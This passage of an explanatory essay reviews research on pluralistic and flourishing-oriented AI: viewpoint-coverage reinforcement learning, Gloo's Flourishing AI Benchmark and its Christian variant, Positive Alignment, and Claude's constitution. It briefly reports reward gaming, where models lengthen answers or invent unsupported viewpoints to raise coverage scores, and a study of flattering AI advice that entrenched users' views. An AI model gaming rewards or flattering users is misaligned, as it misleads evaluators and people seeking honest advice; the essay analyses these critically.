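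These gains suggest that extra viewpoints help, but the full system also had far more material than its rivals. Its small models covered political opinion, and its largest gain on the survey questions was in imitating supporters of political parties. A council would need models trained on accounts of the good life, and somebody would have to choose those accounts. For difficult moral dilemmas, one test of matching a population treated an even split between the two options as the ideal result, whether or not people would actually divide that way.

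### Training one model to cover more views

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained single models to present several views without being asked. During reinforcement learning, an answer could earn up to 1.5 points for covering a list of reference viewpoints, 0.3 for keeping its viewpoints distinct and 0.2 for its format. Each viewpoint in the answer could match only one reference viewpoint, so a vague sentence could not earn credit for several.

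Without the small reward for distinctness, answers kept getting longer during training because the model raised its coverage by writing more. Giving distinctness as much weight as coverage was worse still, reducing one model's score on the easiest questions from about 55 to 44.

Fu and colleagues compared their trained models with models they had only told to give several viewpoints. The table shows how well the answers expressed the reference viewpoints on the researchers' own test. It also shows how much of the range of viewpoints the answers covered on an adjusted version of OvertonBench, an outside benchmark on social and political questions.

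| System | Researchers' own test (0–100) | Outside benchmark (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, told to give several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, after the new training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| *Modular Pluralism* system with a newer main model | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The training clearly helped, since the same small model improved on both tests. The trained model also beat the older arrangement of several models and is simpler to run. It led GPT-5.4 on the researchers' own test but not on the outside benchmark, which is the fairer comparison because the researchers' test used the same source as their training data. The paper calls the reference viewpoints "human", although a language model wrote them and people then reviewed them. A council with access to a strong model could probably do about as well by asking it for several views, but training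 has the advantage when users do not think to ask.

This experiment also complicates the choice between one objective and several, because the researchers trained the model to give plural answers by maximising a single number. That number measured coverage of many views, so the model learned to keep them distinct.

Both experiments measured coverage, the share of the reference viewpoints that appear in an answer. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with *validity*, the share of an answer's viewpoints that people support. Suppose a town's residents hold four views about its budget, and a model lists six, including three of theirs. The answer's coverage is 75% and its validity is 50%. The rewards in Fu and colleagues' training do not directly penalise unsupported views, so a model can invent distinct ones with little loss of reward.

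Better reference lists of viewpoints would help. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that takes its viewpoints from real discussions among members of the public. But a high score would still not show whether each view is explained well enough to guide a choice, or whether anybody chose better after reading the answer.

Tests of how well a model follows a stated view can also miss whether it uses the intended reasoning. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models made decisions under different organisations' policies. In one field, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended reasoning. A model could therefore recommend staying near friends because their company is pleasant, when the user's account treats friendship as good in itself. That model would change its advice if the user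 stopped enjoying their company.

### An attempt to score flourishing

The Flourishing AI Benchmark tries to measure whether a model's answers help people live well. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations, directed the research. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) divides flourishing into seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

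The first six come from work by Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regards religious community as a path to flourishing, not as one of its main components. The benchmark adds faith partly because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that active churchgoers tend to flourish more in other respects. That finding supports treating faith as a cause of flourishing, but not necessarily as a part of it. The other, better reason is that communion with God is central to what many religious people mean by flourishing. Including faith for that reason still commits the benchmark to one side of a dispute between rival accounts.

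A model receives three scores for each dimension. The first is its accuracy on questions with fixed answers. The second comes from other language models, which play experts in that dimension and judge its advice on realistic problems. The third is for its answers to questions from the other dimensions, when a judge considers those answers relevant to this one, so advice about retirement savings may also count towards relationships if it mentions talking to one's family. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three scores, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

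This average, called a geometric mean, rewards balance. A zero in any dimension makes the overall score zero, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining model. The penalty for imbalance is small when the weakest score is well above zero. OpenAI's o3, the highest-scoring model in 2025, scored 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 for everything else. Its overall score was 72, and an ordinary average would have given it 73.

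Treating the seven dimensions equally reflects a particular view of how a person should balance them in life. A hermit who gives up company and money for prayer would do badly by this standard, though he might be living as well as anyone can by his own. The benchmark therefore measures how well models serve one broad conception of the good. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that its dimensions may not apply equally well in every culture.

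The benchmark's questions and judges give further reasons to doubt its scores. About 69% of the 1,229 questions have fixed answers, and most of these come from existing tests. The fixed-answer questions on meaning are from philosophy exams, and a model could answer them all correctly without being able to help someone who finds life pointless. The judges may also reward the way advice is written more than its substance. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, correctly answered 23% of the health questions with fixed answers, about the same as guessing, while o3 answered 78%. Yet the judges gave Llama's health advice 88 out of 100 and o3's 92.

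Scores have risen quickly since then. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) covers 36 models tested by June 2026, and the best scored 83 or 84, short of the company's somewhat arbitrary target of 90. The average faith score rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 79 by December 2025, while no other dimension rose by more than 18 points. Newer models may explain much of this, but such a large jump in one dimension suggests that the scoring may have changed too.

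The June results give another reason for caution. Scores for some of GPT OSS 120B's answers about faith went from 0 in December to the 70s and 80s in June, even though it is an openly published model whose weights do not change. Random variation in its answers or changes in the judge models seem more likely explanations than progress. Gloo says it cannot control how the judge models change.

Other benchmarks also rank the models differently. OpenAI's models led on Gloo's test, but on ImpactBench, which tests whether models both avoid harm and actively provide benefits, recent Claude models came first and GPT-5 models second.

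None of these scores measures how the models affect the people who use them. In the MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,025 Americans, 79% said that AI had influenced their lives positively overall, while about 4% said its influence was negative. These answers are evidence about people's lives, but they don't establish that AI helped, because people can misjudge what is good for them.

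### The Christian version

Gloo also has a version for people who want guidance from a Christian point of view. Its judges play Christian experts and look for biblical grounding and sound theology, according to the *Flourishing AI Initiative*. All 36 models scored lower on this version than on the general one, and the average faith score fell from 80 to 50.

| Model (June 2026) | General score | Christian score |
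|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 84 | 70 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 82 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79 | 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 61 |

The first two models change places when the standard changes, so the ranking depends on whose idea of flourishing it uses.

Gloo concludes, plausibly, that current models lean towards secular assumptions, which matters to a believer who asks for Christian advice and gets vague encouragement. But the Christian version of its benchmark also penalises models for presenting several views. Gloo attributes one model's lower score in June than in December mainly to a shift towards "more pluralistic framing". A low score shows that the model failed to follow a stated view if the user has said they are Christian, but otherwise it may show only that the model did not assume their religion.

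Gloo has a clear conflict of interest because it designed the test, reports that its rivals fail it, and offers a product that does better. When it announced the Christian version, Gloo said that models it had trained on Christian material beat others by more than 30 points on faith. Its published method lets outsiders check some of the work, and its 2026 report warns that the narrowing gap between the two versions may come from testing different models. Independent judges, including Christians from several traditions, would make the scores more credible.

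### What developers and researchers now propose

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing harm is not enough, and that AI systems should also actively support flourishing in ways that users shape for themselves. The group includes researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They compare the change they propose to one in psychology, which long concentrated on mental illness and later began to study what makes life go well.

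They decline to choose between the main theories of well-being and suggest that the theories' ingredients support each other, because virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness. This is often true, but it does not help a system advise people in cases where the theories disagree, such as that of a man who loses every friend because he is honest.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose a research programme that has produced few results so far. Their suggestions include choosing training data that shows good judgement, drawing on ethical traditions from many cultures, and letting communities adapt a shared base model. They also list Gloo's benchmark as an early way to measure flourishing. If developers adopted it as a target, they would be training models towards its seven dimensions.

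Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models does not commit them to a single ethical theory. According to *Claude's new constitution*, the post that announced it, Anthropic treats the document as the final authority on Claude's behaviour and uses it at several stages of training. Under the constitution, Claude should emphasise cooperation, compromise and terms that many different people could accept where ethical traditions disagree. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues, but it should also avoid false balance when the evidence is clear.

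The preference for widely acceptable terms resembles Rawls's, and like his, it is a moral position that some people reject. Claude's constitution also leaves Anthropic in charge. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the document does not specify who must approve changes. The document does state that it may be unclear or contradictory in places.

In a separate statement on politics, Anthropic says that a model fails to respect users' independence if it argues more persuasively for one side. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness in the company's own evaluation. But a model can treat two sides equally without presenting every reasonable view. For example, it could be even-handed between supporters of institutes and festivals but never mention retreats. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding that models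 which cover more viewpoints tend to score somewhat lower on political neutrality.

### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that any system built to promote flourishing will promote somebody's idea of it and push that idea on users who never asked. In response, Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish "consented guidance", in which a user authorises a system to help with the user's own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They compare consented guidance to consulting a doctor, who knows more than the patient but leaves the decision to them.

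A model built to do well on Gloo's Christian benchmark may be less paternalistic than one built for its general benchmark, provided that only people who want Christian guidance use it. The general benchmark applies seven dimensions to everyone, including people who would reject one of them.

The comparison with doctors is weaker. Patients and doctors mostly agree about what health is, whereas people disagree about what flourishing is. Patients can also get a second opinion, but most users of an AI system accept its default settings without knowing which values shaped them, so their consent means little.

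Defenders can reply that no default is free of values. A system that does whatever its user asks follows a crude desire theory of the good, which might leave someone trying to give up gambling worse off. This is a good argument against pretending to be neutral, but it does not justify hidden guidance. A developer can do better by stating the default account of the good, making it easy to change, and having the system ask before it brings up goals the user has not mentioned.

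### The charge of false balance

Presenting a range of views can make a weak position look as respectable as a strong one. If a council member asks whether a disabled resident could manage on four hours of care a week, a model that answered "some say yes, others say no" would treat a factual question about washing and meals as a matter of opinion. The constitution's exception for clear evidence gives the right answer here, because a care professional can find out what happens when the resident gets four hours of care instead of five.

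Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has. This helps with factual questions, where readers need to know how strong the evidence is, but it is less helpful for accounts of flourishing. Telling a resident that 60% of the town holds the achievement account encourages her to treat its popularity as a reason to adopt it, and there is no agreed measure of how certain each account is. The model would do better to give the main reasons for each account and the strongest objection to it.

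The case is harder when residents disagree about whether a need matters. Some might sincerely believe the town owes its disabled members nothing. A model asked to describe local opinion should report that view, but a model helping the council draft plans should apply the needs floor, however many residents oppose it. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between describing what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs.

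### Telling users what they want to hear

A system that follows each user's values may simply agree with them. The Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* describes a 2026 study by Stanford researchers in *Science*, in which people found flattering AI advice more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return for more. They also became more convinced they were in the right in a dispute and less willing to apologise. Training on users' ratings would tend to make this worse, because people rate highly what they enjoy hearing.

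Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training models towards good judgement will prevent flattery more reliably than fixing each failure after it appears. The idea is untested in AI, and they support it mainly by analogy with psychology, where building people's strengths can also reduce their symptoms.

Following a person's account of the good also differs from approving of their choices, because an account rules some choices out. Suppose a resident who holds the fellowship account wants to skip a close friend's wedding to finish a report, and asks a model to agree that this is fine. A model faithful to her account would tell her that she has good reason to go. Researchers could test models on such cases, where a user's stated values conflict with their present wishes, and count how often a model sides with the wishes.

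The model must also be open to correction. She may know that the friend would rather she kept her job, or she may have begun to doubt the fellowship account altogether. If the model holds her to values she no longer accepts, it avoids flattery but becomes paternalistic. It should say plainly what her stated account implies, ask whether she still holds it, and leave the decision to her.
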